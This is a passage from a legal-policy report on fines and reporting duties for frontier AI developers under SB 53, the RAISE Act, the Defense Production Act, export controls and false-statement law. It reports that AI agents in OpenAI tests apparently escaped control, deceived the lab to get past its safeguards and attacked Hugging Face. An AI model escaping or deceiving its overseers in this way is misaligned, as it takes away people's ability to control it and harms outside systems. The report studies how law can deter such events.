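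The fourth kind is less clear. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. KQED's conclusion is probably right, but OpenAI would have been taking a small legal risk by relying on it.

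New York uses the same four definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied to the attack either, even if the RAISE Act had been in force. A higher maximum fine would have made no difference in either state, because neither law would have required the attack to be reported.

A report on this attack would have added little to what the state could soon read in the news, because the victim had found the intrusion and published it. The gap in the law matters more for incidents with no outside witness. According to Xinhua's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI later acknowledged to California investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If SB 53 had covered 80 of them and OpenAI had reported none to the state, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million. That is a tenth of what the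 example firm would need to face, but far more than the maximum for a single violation.

### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53's penalty clause. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, misled the public about its precautions, and obstructed the state's investigation.

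SB 53 might still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and California courts let the state prove an unlawful practice by showing a violation of another statute. Two of SB 53's triggers resemble Bonta's allegations that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and "failed to comply with its own internal policies." To use the second allegation under SB 53, however, the state would have to show that the policies were part of the company's frontier AI framework.

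The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. It also seeks orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but it can apply to many more violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If the state proved that both defendants had misled 160,000 customers, and the court counted each customer separately, the penalties would total $800 million.

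In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, and the appeals court upheld roughly 240,000 violations. These were mostly brochures and other marketing that reached doctors and patients. OpenAI's assurances about its research environment may have reached fewer people who relied on them, so the state may struggle to prove as many violations.

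The older law has other advantages for the state. It gives the state four years to sue, and the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge, rather than a jury, decides civil penalty cases under it.

Taking away OpenAI's profits could cost the company more than any fine under SB 53, but the state would have to connect those profits to the alleged violations. That will be difficult where the alleged violations involve tests of models that OpenAI hadn't released.

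Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Even if other labs have the same problem, that is a weak defense to a claim of deception, but it is a good argument for a reporting duty that applies to all of them, since a lawsuit against one developer gives the state no regular information about the rest.

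Others have also invoked general laws. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, as Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out. They seek only court orders, because private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and they must show they lost money or property. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

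These laws are a poor substitute for a duty to report. Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. The state would have less basis for such a claim against a developer that had promised nothing, but under a reporting duty that developer would violate the law by saying nothing.

### Narrow triggers and small fines

The table gives the maximum statutory penalties for a large frontier developer with no earlier violations. It leaves out anything a state might collect under general laws.

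| Conduct | California | New York from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hides a training run and doesn't use or release the model | $0 | $0 if registered |
| Never reports a harmless loss of control | $0 | $0 |
| Reports a deadly incident 100 days late | $1 million | $1 million |
| Breaks one promise in its framework | $1 million | $1 million |
| Never sends three quarterly summaries | $3 million | $3 million or $7 million |
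| Stays unregistered for 100 days | No such duty | $1.1 million |

Multiplying every fine by 800 would not change the fines that are zero, so it would still give a developer no reason to tell the state about a hidden training run or a loss of control that hurt nobody. Officials would most like to hear about these events early, because they can still do something before anyone is harmed.

Broader reporting triggers with the existing fines would probably do more. Developers would lose little by reporting many incidents confidentially, so a $1 million penalty may be enough to make them report those. It would still be too small for an incident that could delay an important release or frighten investors. Broader triggers would also bring in many trivial reports unless the legislature set a minimum level of severity, such as an agent gaining unauthorized access to a system outside the company.

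### The case for modest penalties in a first law

Part of the case for SB 53's $1 million penalty is political, since a penalty in force is more useful to the state than a $200 million penalty in a vetoed bill. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which based its penalties on compute cost, a year before he signed SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that SB 53's supporters had worked to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

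Modest penalties also make sense when no court has interpreted the law's terms. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face test fell within the exclusion for evaluations, or about what OpenAI's framework required. A very large fine for guessing wrong would punish honest developers along with dishonest ones.

The best argument for a low maximum fine is that a high one would discourage developers from making specific promises in their safety frameworks. Suppose a developer makes 50 such promises and has a 2% chance each year of accidentally breaking each one. It should expect one violation a year. If every violation were discovered and drew the maximum fine, the promises would cost the developer $1 million a year under SB 53 and $800 million a year under a maximum set for the example firm. At the higher figure, its lawyers would delete most of the promises, and the public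 would learn less about how the firm manages risk.

That argument doesn't apply to concealment, because a firm can't reduce its liability for hiding a deadly incident by promising less. A legislature could therefore keep the $1 million cap for broken promises and set a much higher one for deliberate failures to report. California and New York use the same cap for both.

Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills suggests that small fines can work if the state actually imposes them. California has not yet announced a penalty under SB 53, so developers have no evidence that its attorney general will impose one.

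Penalties in a first law can also be hard to raise later. New York has already dropped its original maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and a developer fighting a larger federal fine could cite both states' penalties as evidence of the appropriate amount. New York's new office must report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act. California's annual review, due from January 2027, covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the $1 million cap or the definition of a critical safety incident.

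## Two federal precedents: the Defense Production Act and export controls

BIS, which proposed the 2024 reporting rule, works under two laws with very different penalties. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the 2023 reporting order, sets a $10,000 fine for refusing to report, an amount the example firm takes in every five seconds. Under export-control law, BIS reached a $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate in April 2023.

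### The penalty behind the 2023 reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports from industry. Anyone who "willfully fails to perform any act required" faces, upon conviction, a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the official text on govinfo. An official who willfully leaks a company's confidential answers faces the same penalty under *Title 50, §4555*.

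The section has no civil penalty, so the government has to convict a firm of a crime before it can collect any money. It can instead ask a court for an injunction to enforce the Act. A Commerce Department regulation on reports about arms sales, 15 C.F.R. § 701.6, provides for this, and the government could presumably do the same for reports about AI.

The new section on AI in the 2024 BIS proposal had no penalty clause, so a firm that ignored it would have faced only the Act's own penalty (Federal Register, 2024). If a firm filed an incomplete notice, BIS would have asked it to correct the notice within 14 days, and would have asked again if the new version was also incomplete. BIS also copied the definition of "knowledge" from its export rules, which covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The definition would have had no effect, because the proposed section does not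 use the word anywhere else.

Firms would have had one technical defense. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to reuse its existing number for surveys of defense suppliers. If that number had expired, a developer could have deliberately ignored the request without penalty until BIS renewed the number.

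### How a general statute raises the fine

The maximum fine is higher than $10,000 because a general law on criminal fines, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, also applies. Under that law, an organization can be fined up to $200,000 for a Class A misdemeanor that causes no death, a class that includes crimes with a maximum prison term of one year. A lower fine in a specific law prevails only if that law exempts the offense "by specific reference," according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 3571*. Section 705 has no such exemption.

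Section 3571 also allows a fine of twice the gross gain from the crime, or twice the gross loss to someone else. The table applies these limits to the example firm, assuming it leaves its run out of three quarterly reports and prosecutors charge each omission separately.

| Limit | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| $10,000 per missing report | $30,000 |
| $200,000 per missing report | $600,000 |
| Twice the gain, if the jury finds a gain of $60 million | $120 million |
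| Twice the gain, if the jury finds a gain of $200 million | $400 million |

Prosecutors would have trouble reaching the last two figures. They would have to prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, how much money the firm made by not reporting, because *Southern Union* later extended the jury rule from *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) to criminal fines. The Justice Department alerted its lawyers to *Apprendi*'s effect on fines based on gain in a 2008 manual.

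Most of the $200 million comes from avoiding a delay to the model's release. The firm's lawyers would argue that this isn't a gain "from the offense", since the law never required the firm to wait for approval. The government could answer that the firm hid the run in order to avoid the delay. Even if the government is right, a judge may refuse to use the gain if calculating it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. In that case the maximum falls from $400 million to $600,000.

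### Why willfulness is hard to prove

A crime of willful failure to report doesn't cover an engineer who leaves reinforcement learning out of the total by mistake, and it may not cover a firm that arranges its work to avoid a report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and learned that a cash payment above $10,000 would trigger a report to the government. He then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, 5–4, because prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting up the money was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid the reports. Congress removed the willfulness requirement from that offense later that year.

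A developer that splits one large training run into two smaller ones could use the same defense. It would be less convincing from a company with a large legal department. An email showing that a lawyer warned against the plan would weaken the defense further, but prosecutors would first have to obtain that email.

A firm could also say that it thought the order was unlawful. The Act covers information needed to administer it, including studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS argued that military equipment makers would depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. A developer of consumer chatbots could object that this reasoning would cover almost any important technology. No court ever ruled on whether the Act covers AI reports. If the developer refused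 openly and had a lawyer's written opinion supporting its position, a jury might doubt that it had acted willfully. This defense would help less if the developer hid the run, since a firm that believes it has a legal right to refuse has little reason to hide.

Suppose officials discover a quarter of hidden runs but can prove willfulness in only half of those cases. The firm then has a 12.5% chance of punishment, and the fine needed to deter it rises from $800 million to $1.6 billion. The threat of prison may deter more than the fine, because it falls on the executive who decides not to file, and the company can't serve the sentence for them.

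### The firms that answered anyway

Companies answered the government's questions about AI despite these weak penalties. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building, or planning to build, models covered by President Biden's order. Its proposal that September referred to companies that had completed the survey, but didn't give their number or mention whether any had refused.

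Supporters of light penalties can fairly cite this. Leading developers want good relations with the federal government, and BIS also decides whether to grant export licenses that some of them or their suppliers need. A criminal conviction, even for a misdemeanor, would embarrass a company that sells to governments and banks.

But reporting cost companies little. BIS estimated that the quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies split that work equally and paid $300 an hour, each would spend about $100,000 a year. The agency thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, and that the computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use." Most companies therefore had no large run to hide. They could also describe their plans with little risk that BIS would interfere, because the order gave the agency no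 power to stop them.

The survey shows that a small penalty can be enough when a report costs little, which the deterrence formula also predicts. It can't show what a firm would do if an honest answer cost it $200 million.

### Whether the power still exists

No developer has to file these reports now, because President Trump revoked the order that required them. The power behind the order still exists, but Congress has to keep renewing it. Most of the Act's powers lapsed after September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, then extended them to September 30, 2026 in the annual defense bill passed in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

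The next extension was even shorter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of part of a stopgap funding package, moved the date to December 11, 2026. The final version apparently kept that language, and the package became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

At the end of November, Congress had not passed another stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining a stopgap with the defense bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). That package would be an obvious place to extend the Act again.

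A House bill, H.R. 7688, would provide a longer renewal, keeping the expiring powers until September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The president's power to demand information might survive a lapse of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." If the Act expired on December 11, 2026, the government could argue that it may keep demanding reports until December 2028. A developer would reply that section 705 isn't among the sections that the Act's expiry clause exempts from expiration. The government probably has the better argument, because the two-year phrase would otherwise have no purpose.

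BIS still conducts industry surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense. Newsroom America files the announcement under the Defense Production Act. A president could probably use another survey to ask AI developers about training runs without new legislation. The penalty for ignoring it would be the same as in 2024.

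### Export controls punish without proof of intent

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS decide which goods, software and technology need an export license. Its penalties are far heavier than those for refusing to report under the Defense Production Act.

| | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Export Control Reform Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil penalty per violation | None | $374,474 (2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
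| Proof of intent for a civil penalty | No civil penalty | Generally not needed |
| Criminal fine for a company | $200,000 or twice the gain or loss | $1 million or twice the gain or loss |
| Maximum prison term | 1 year | 20 years |
| Who imposes the fine | A court, after a conviction | BIS for civil penalties, a court for criminal ones |

Civil liability under export rules is usually strict. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties under an earlier export law without showing that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Prosecutors must prove willfulness to win a criminal conviction. If they can't, BIS can still bring a civil case over the same shipment, and the maximum civil penalty rises with the value of the sale.

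At first, strict liability would suit AI developers less well than it suits exporters. Exporters can look up a product's classification and ask BIS for advice before they ship it. A developer deciding whether the computing used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations has no comparable rulings to consult. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to give binding answers to developers' questions before they start a training run.

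### How BIS calculates a penalty

BIS's published guidelines for civil penalties start with the value of the transaction, which investigators normally take from invoices, shipping papers or customs filings. If those documents don't establish the value, investigators may use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the company. For leased equipment, they generally use the value of the lease.

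They then decide whether the case is egregious. The main considerations are whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, how badly the conduct undermined the purpose of the controls, and how large and experienced the company is. Under rules in force since September 2024, the range for the base penalty depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company disclosed the violation itself, which halves the upper limit. The ranges shown here are for an illegal sale of $10 million.

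| | Company reported it | Company didn't report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS adjusts the base penalty for the facts of the case. A good compliance program, promptly fixing the problem and substantial help with the investigation all reduce it, as does evidence that BIS would have granted a license if the company had asked. Recklessness or an effort by managers to hide the sale increases it. Most companies then negotiate a settlement, but a company can instead contest the charges before an administrative law judge.

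The phrase "up to" gives BIS wide discretion. For an egregious $10 million sale that the company did not disclose, the guidelines permit a base penalty of $20 million, but they also permit one of $2 million. This discretion makes it easier to be lenient about honest mistakes, but it also lets a company that plans to break the rules hope for a low penalty.

### Seagate's sales to Huawei

The Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its list of restricted buyers in May 2019. In August 2020, the department extended the controls to many products made outside the United States. Foreign factories then needed a license to supply Huawei with products made using certain American technology, or equipment based on that technology.

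Three companies dominated the world market for hard disk drives. After the rule changed, Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued, became Huawei's only source of hard drives, and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with it. According to BIS, Seagate committed 429 violations between August 17, 2020 and September 29, 2021, selling more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion without a license in deals involving Huawei.

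Seagate settled on April 19, 2023 for $300 million, which BIS called the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. The penalty was about 27% of the value of the sales, or roughly $41 a drive. BIS said it was more than double its estimate of the net profit from the sales. It was also around 14% of the statutory maximum, which was twice the value of the sales, or about $2.2 billion.

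Seagate could pay in installments of $15 million a quarter for five years, starting in October 2023. At 5% interest, those payments were worth about $260 million when it settled. The company also had to complete three audits of its compliance with the rule, one of them by an outside consultant. BIS suspended an order denying Seagate's export privileges, on condition that it made the payments and completed the audits.

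Seagate said it had believed at the time that the sales were legal, but the size of the penalty suggests that BIS was prepared to treat at least some of them as egregious. Under the guidelines then in force, the base penalty for an ordinary case was at most $250,000 per violation, or about $107 million for 429 violations, and the settlement was nearly three times that amount.

### Deterrence or only punishment

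Seagate's sales ended in September 2021, about eleven months before BIS sent the company its proposed charges and nineteen months before the penalty, so the settlement did not stop them. To show that the penalty deterred other exporters, researchers would have to compare illegal sales across the industry before and after April 2023, as Shimshack and Ward did for pollution from paper mills. But nobody has a reliable count of illegal exports, because most of the evidence comes from the cases BIS catches.

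ZTE's earlier and much larger penalty hadn't stopped Seagate either. In 2017, the Chinese equipment maker agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. But ZTE had organized a scheme to evade American sanctions, while Seagate said it had read a new and complicated rule in its own favor. Managers who think they are obeying the law don't weigh the penalty for breaking it, though a large fine can still make it seem worthwhile to get a second legal opinion or ask BIS.

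The best evidence of deterrence comes from Seagate's two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba. They faced the same rule and the same maximum penalty, twice the value of each sale, and they gave up a large customer before BIS had fined anyone under it. They may have read the rule more cautiously or feared for their reputations, but the size of the penalty probably influenced their lawyers' advice.

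A fine of about twice the profit removes the incentive to sell only if the chance of detection is at least half. Seagate had good reason to expect discovery, so a fine of that size would be enough. Its finance chief said publicly in September 2020 that the company saw no particular restriction on shipping to Huawei, and its two competitors knew that it had taken over their orders. In October 2021, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report concluding that Seagate had probably violated the rule.

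A secret training run has no foreign customer and may have no competitor who notices it. The example firm has a 25% chance of being caught, so even with a penalty of twice the gain, hiding the run would still be worth $100 million on average.

### Putting a value on a missing report

Export controls already include reporting duties, and BIS's penalties for neglecting them have been small. American companies and their foreign affiliates must tell the agency when a customer asks them to join an unapproved boycott, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. In 2023, a United Arab Emirates subsidiary of the American manufacturer Regal Beloit paid $283,500 to settle 84 alleged failures to report such requests, an average of $3,375 each. The company had disclosed the violations itself, and the harm was minor compared with what a hidden frontier model could cause. But the case shows that a reporting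 violation can draw a small penalty even under a law that also allows penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars.

To impose a penalty on the scale of Seagate's for a hidden run, a legislature would have to assign the run a value. That value could be the cost of the computation, the market value of the model, or the economic benefit to the company, which is the fallback in BIS's guidelines. In the table, the maximum penalty is twice the assigned value, and the last column shows 14% of that maximum, the same proportion Seagate paid.

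| Value assigned to the hidden run | Maximum fine | Fine at Seagate's share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with a flat maximum for each of three missing reports | $1.1 million | $150,000 |
| Benefit of hiding it, $200 million | $400 million | $54 million |
| Cost of the run, $2 billion | $4 billion | $540 million |
| Model's expected profit, $10 billion | $20 billion | $2.7 billion |

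The cost of the run is the most practical of these. For an $800 million penalty, BIS would have to seek only 20% of the maximum on this basis, compared with the 14% of its maximum that Seagate paid. Investigators could estimate the cost from chip purchases, power bills and the price of renting similar chips, even if the firm disputed what it gained by hiding the run.

Basing the maximum penalty on the model's market value would produce enormous penalties for the most successful developers, whether or not a report would have changed their profits. Market value would also be hard to calculate for a model that the firm has used only for its own research. If the model turned out badly, the maximum could fall almost to nothing, even though the firm had hidden the same run and put the public at the same risk.

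A sale is also easier to value than a training run because buyer and seller normally agree on a price before anyone suspects a violation, and each keeps records. A developer that trains on its own chips sets its own internal prices. It could charge the project very little for electricity and chips, then show investigators a cost of $500 million for a run that would have cost an outside customer $2 billion. A statute should therefore use market prices, as SB 1047 did.

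BIS can't apply export-control penalties to the reporting duty by moving it from the Defense Production Act to the Export Control Reform Act. The latter mainly covers exports, transfers abroad and certain support for foreign weapons and intelligence programs. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there may not have exported anything. Congress would have to write the duty into a new law with export-style penalties.

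The new law would also need a different procedure. The foreign-commerce exception to *Jarkesy* helps BIS bring export cases before an administrative law judge, but it would probably not cover a domestic training run. Congress could copy BIS's maximum penalty of twice the value of the transaction, and the factors BIS uses to adjust a penalty, but leave the final decision to a federal court. The government would have to persuade a jury that a firm had failed to report a run, but it could win a substantial civil penalty without proving that the firm knew it was breaking the law.

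## False statements and criminal liability

Federal law punishes filing a false report about a training run more heavily than filing nothing. Willfully ignoring a demand for information under the Defense Production Act carries up to a year in prison. Lying in the answer carries up to five years under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers false statements in almost any dealing with the federal government.

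### Why a lie costs more than silence

A firm that files nothing may not know about the duty, or may have miscounted the operations used in training. A false report is usually better evidence of intent, because somebody had to choose the number. It can also do more damage, because officials might ask about a missing report, but a reassuring one gives them a reason to stop looking.

A firm that doubts the government's right to ask a question may have a defense if it refuses to answer, but not if it lies. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court wrote that the legal system offers ways to challenge the government's questions and that "lying is not one of them."

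Because a false report carries a heavier penalty than a missing one, a developer with something to hide does better to stay silent, which is also harder for officials to detect. Congress could fix this by requiring every large developer to file each quarter, even if only to state that it had no covered runs. A developer would then have to lie to hide a covered run. This wouldn't help with a laboratory the regulator doesn't know about.

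Section 1001 covers some silence as well as false statements, because it also prohibits concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device." According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, prosecutors in a concealment case must prove that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. They don't need to prove this when someone makes a false statement. A developer that volunteers a false operation count for a training run to federal officials today could therefore face prosecution, even though no federal law requires it to report the run.

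### The five elements

In an earlier example, a firm reports 9 × 10^25 operations when its logs show 1.4 × 10^26. To convict the firm under section 1001, prosecutors would have to prove five things beyond a reasonable doubt.

The first is a statement. The report qualifies, and so would an unsworn answer on the phone.

The statement must also be false. Suppose the firm wrote that "the pretraining run used 9 × 10^25 operations," and the other 5 × 10^25 came from reinforcement learning. That sentence would be literally true. Courts accept literal truth as a defense under section 1001, but the manual notes that they read the defense narrowly and that it generally fails if the answer is true on one reading of an ambiguous question and false on another. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a borrower who owed $219,000 had told bank regulators' contractors that he borrowed $110,000, the amount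 of his first loan. The Supreme Court held that the law on false statements to banks doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. *Thompson* concerned a different statute, but a reporting form should still prevent this argument by asking for the total across all stages and listing the stages.

Third, the falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision. Officials don't have to believe the report or even read it. Reporting a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25 is plainly material, because it puts the run below the reporting threshold. Reporting a run of 2 × 10^26 as 1.8 × 10^26 is a closer case, since the firm has to report either way. Prosecutors would need to show that the size of a run could affect which developers officials question.

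Fourth, the defendant must have acted knowingly and willfully. Some courts require only a deliberate statement that the speaker knew was false. The Department of Justice also expects its prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful in a general sense, though not which law it broke. This knowledge is easier to prove than it was in *Ratzlaf*, because few executives could plausibly claim to think lying to a federal agency is legal. A warning above the signature line would make it even easier to prove.

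Prosecutors may struggle to find one person who knew a report was false. An engineer may know the reinforcement learning total, while the lawyer who fills in the form has never seen it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and held that the jury could combine what different employees knew. Another appeals court rejected that approach in a 2010 case about false claims for government money. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if one employee knew both the true total and the reported one.

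The last element is federal jurisdiction, which courts read broadly. The manual cites a conviction for giving falsified test reports to a private company that was building a nuclear plant under federal regulation. Lying to an outside assessor licensed under the FRONTIER Act would probably fall under federal jurisdiction too, but a false report sent only to California probably wouldn't.

Prosecutors already apply section 1001 to technical measurements. The Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Falsifying Documents Related to Testing of Equipment* describes defendants who created false calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear power plants. Unlike perjury under the traditional rule, the offense can be proved by one witness's uncorroborated testimony, so one former engineer might be enough to prove that a reported count was false.

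### Falsifying the logs

A firm that changes its logs to match a false total it reported may also violate a separate law, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of an agency's work. The maximum is 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for the false report itself. The law can apply before an investigation starts, if the person acts in contemplation of one.

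Destroying records is a crime under section 1519 only if the person intends to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or other federal matter. A firm that deletes all training logs after 90 days to save storage does not commit this crime, though it may violate a record-keeping rule. An engineer who deletes one run's logs the day after a regulator's letter arrives faces a serious risk of prosecution, because the timing suggests intent to obstruct.

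These offenses often occur together. According to the Department of Justice, an auditor named Johnson submitted backdated documents to the SEC as though they were authentic and then lied about them in sworn testimony. He pleaded guilty in 2018.

### The civil rules on false statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, prohibit false statements without making them crimes.

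| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Any about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and a large developer's statements about following its framework | Those in a transparency report, on topics the report must cover |
| Must the falsehood be material? | Yes | No |
| Must the developer know it is false? | No | Yes |
| Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith? | Yes | Yes |

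California's rule on false statements isn't limited to official filings, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. The rule makes an exception for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable. The exception doesn't cover an engineer who sincerely says a model is safe without having looked at the test results, because the statement isn't reasonable, or one who presents a plausible calculation while knowing the answer is wrong, because the engineer isn't acting in good faith.

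The same exception protects developers much less under section 4(e), because they can rarely claim good faith when they know a statement is inaccurate. It may mainly excuse harmless simplifications, such as rounding a figure, which the section would otherwise prohibit because it has no materiality requirement.

Neither rule clearly covers a false operation count. A federal transparency report covers topics such as release dates, intended uses and risk assessments, but not computation. A false count would violate section 4(e) only if it distorted the report's account of one of those topics, for example because the developer used the count to decide which risk tests to run. California would similarly have to show that the count was a statement about catastrophic risk or its management.

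The federal bill's rules for other filings don't follow a clear pattern. False information in the registration statement carries a penalty of $10,000 a day, with no exception for honest mistakes. A very large developer that makes a material misrepresentation or omission in its response to an outside assessment can owe up to $1 million a day, again with no stated requirement of knowledge. The bill prohibits assessors from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine, and the main sanction is the loss of their license.

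The bill has no false-statement clause for incident reports or quarterly risk summaries. The government could argue that a false incident report isn't the report the bill requires, so the general penalty for failing to report applies. That argument is plausible if the whole report is invented, but weaker if a single fact is wrong. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on section 1001. As written, the bill could cost a developer $10,000 a day for an outdated office address, without proof of fault, but it has no specific civil penalty for deliberately lying about stolen weights. Congress could extend section 4(e) to every filing under the bill and add a materiality requirement.

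### Four hard cases

For example, a firm might assume that its chips will run at 28% of their top speed and report a planned run of 9.1 × 10^25 operations. If the chips reach 40%, the run will use 1.3 × 10^26 operations, making the estimate 30% too low. The firm would have committed no crime if nobody knew that the figure was wrong. Under a civil rule like California's, the result would depend on whether 28% was a reasonable guess. If the firm's last three runs all reached about 40%, it probably wasn't. Once the firm's dashboard shows the true speed, repeating the old figure in the next quarterly report would be a lie. A form that asks for the assumed chip speed as well as the total would make both unreasonable estimates and lies easier to spot.

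In the second case, a firm lists a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as three runs of 5 × 10^25. If each stage continued from the previous stage's weights, the three entries describe one run and the report is false. A shared project name and budget would help prove the firm knew this. If the firm instead uses the split to justify filing nothing, prosecutors would have to rely on the concealment clause, and they could present the false paperwork as the "scheme." The law is less clear if the firm trained three models separately and then merged their weights. The FRONTIER Act counts later changes to "a preceding foundation model," but a merged model has three. A firm that followed a lawyer's honest advice on that question probably didn't act willfully.

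Several courts accept "willful blindness" in place of knowledge under section 1001, so an executive who avoids asking whether a report is accurate may still be liable. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. An executive who tells staff to leave reinforcement learning out of all briefings until the filing date fits that description. An executive who is merely too busy to check does not, even if a careful person would have checked.

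The wording of the signature block can reduce the problem. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint against a chief executive who allegedly signed a filing and its certification without reading either. If the signature block of a training report includes the words "I have reviewed this report and the logs behind it," an executive who signs without doing so makes a false statement, whether or not the reported number is accurate.

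A true report can later become inaccurate. Suppose a developer correctly reports 9.5 × 10^25 operations in January, then uses another 10^25 for fine-tuning in April. California's law and the federal bill both count later fine-tuning by the developer, so the total is now 1.05 × 10^26. The January statement was true when the developer made it, so the later fine-tuning doesn't make it a crime. Any violation would be the failure to file again.

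Existing duties to correct a report have gaps. California law provides only that a developer that learns more about an incident "may file an amended report." The federal bill requires a new registration statement when ownership or contact details materially change, and a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. For very large developers, outside assessors must also report within seven days if they determine that certain earlier representations are no longer accurate. None of these rules requires a developer to correct an operation count for a model it uses only internally. A law on training runs should set a deadline for correction, perhaps 30 days after the total crosses the threshold.

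### Making an executive sign

A person who writes a false report can go to prison, and so can a manager who knowingly orders it. But a chief executive isn't normally criminally liable just because a subordinate lied. Lawmakers have two established ways to make senior executives more accountable.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 906 of the act, codified as *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that its periodic financial reports comply with securities law and fairly present the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For a willful false certification, the maximums are 20 years and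 $5 million.

These penalties apply to officers who sign, which leaves open whether an officer who refuses to sign can be prosecuted. In *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Biden (2003) put into the Senate record a letter in which the Justice Department confirmed that it could prosecute such officers under existing criminal provisions. A training-run law could avoid the question by setting a penalty for a missing signature.

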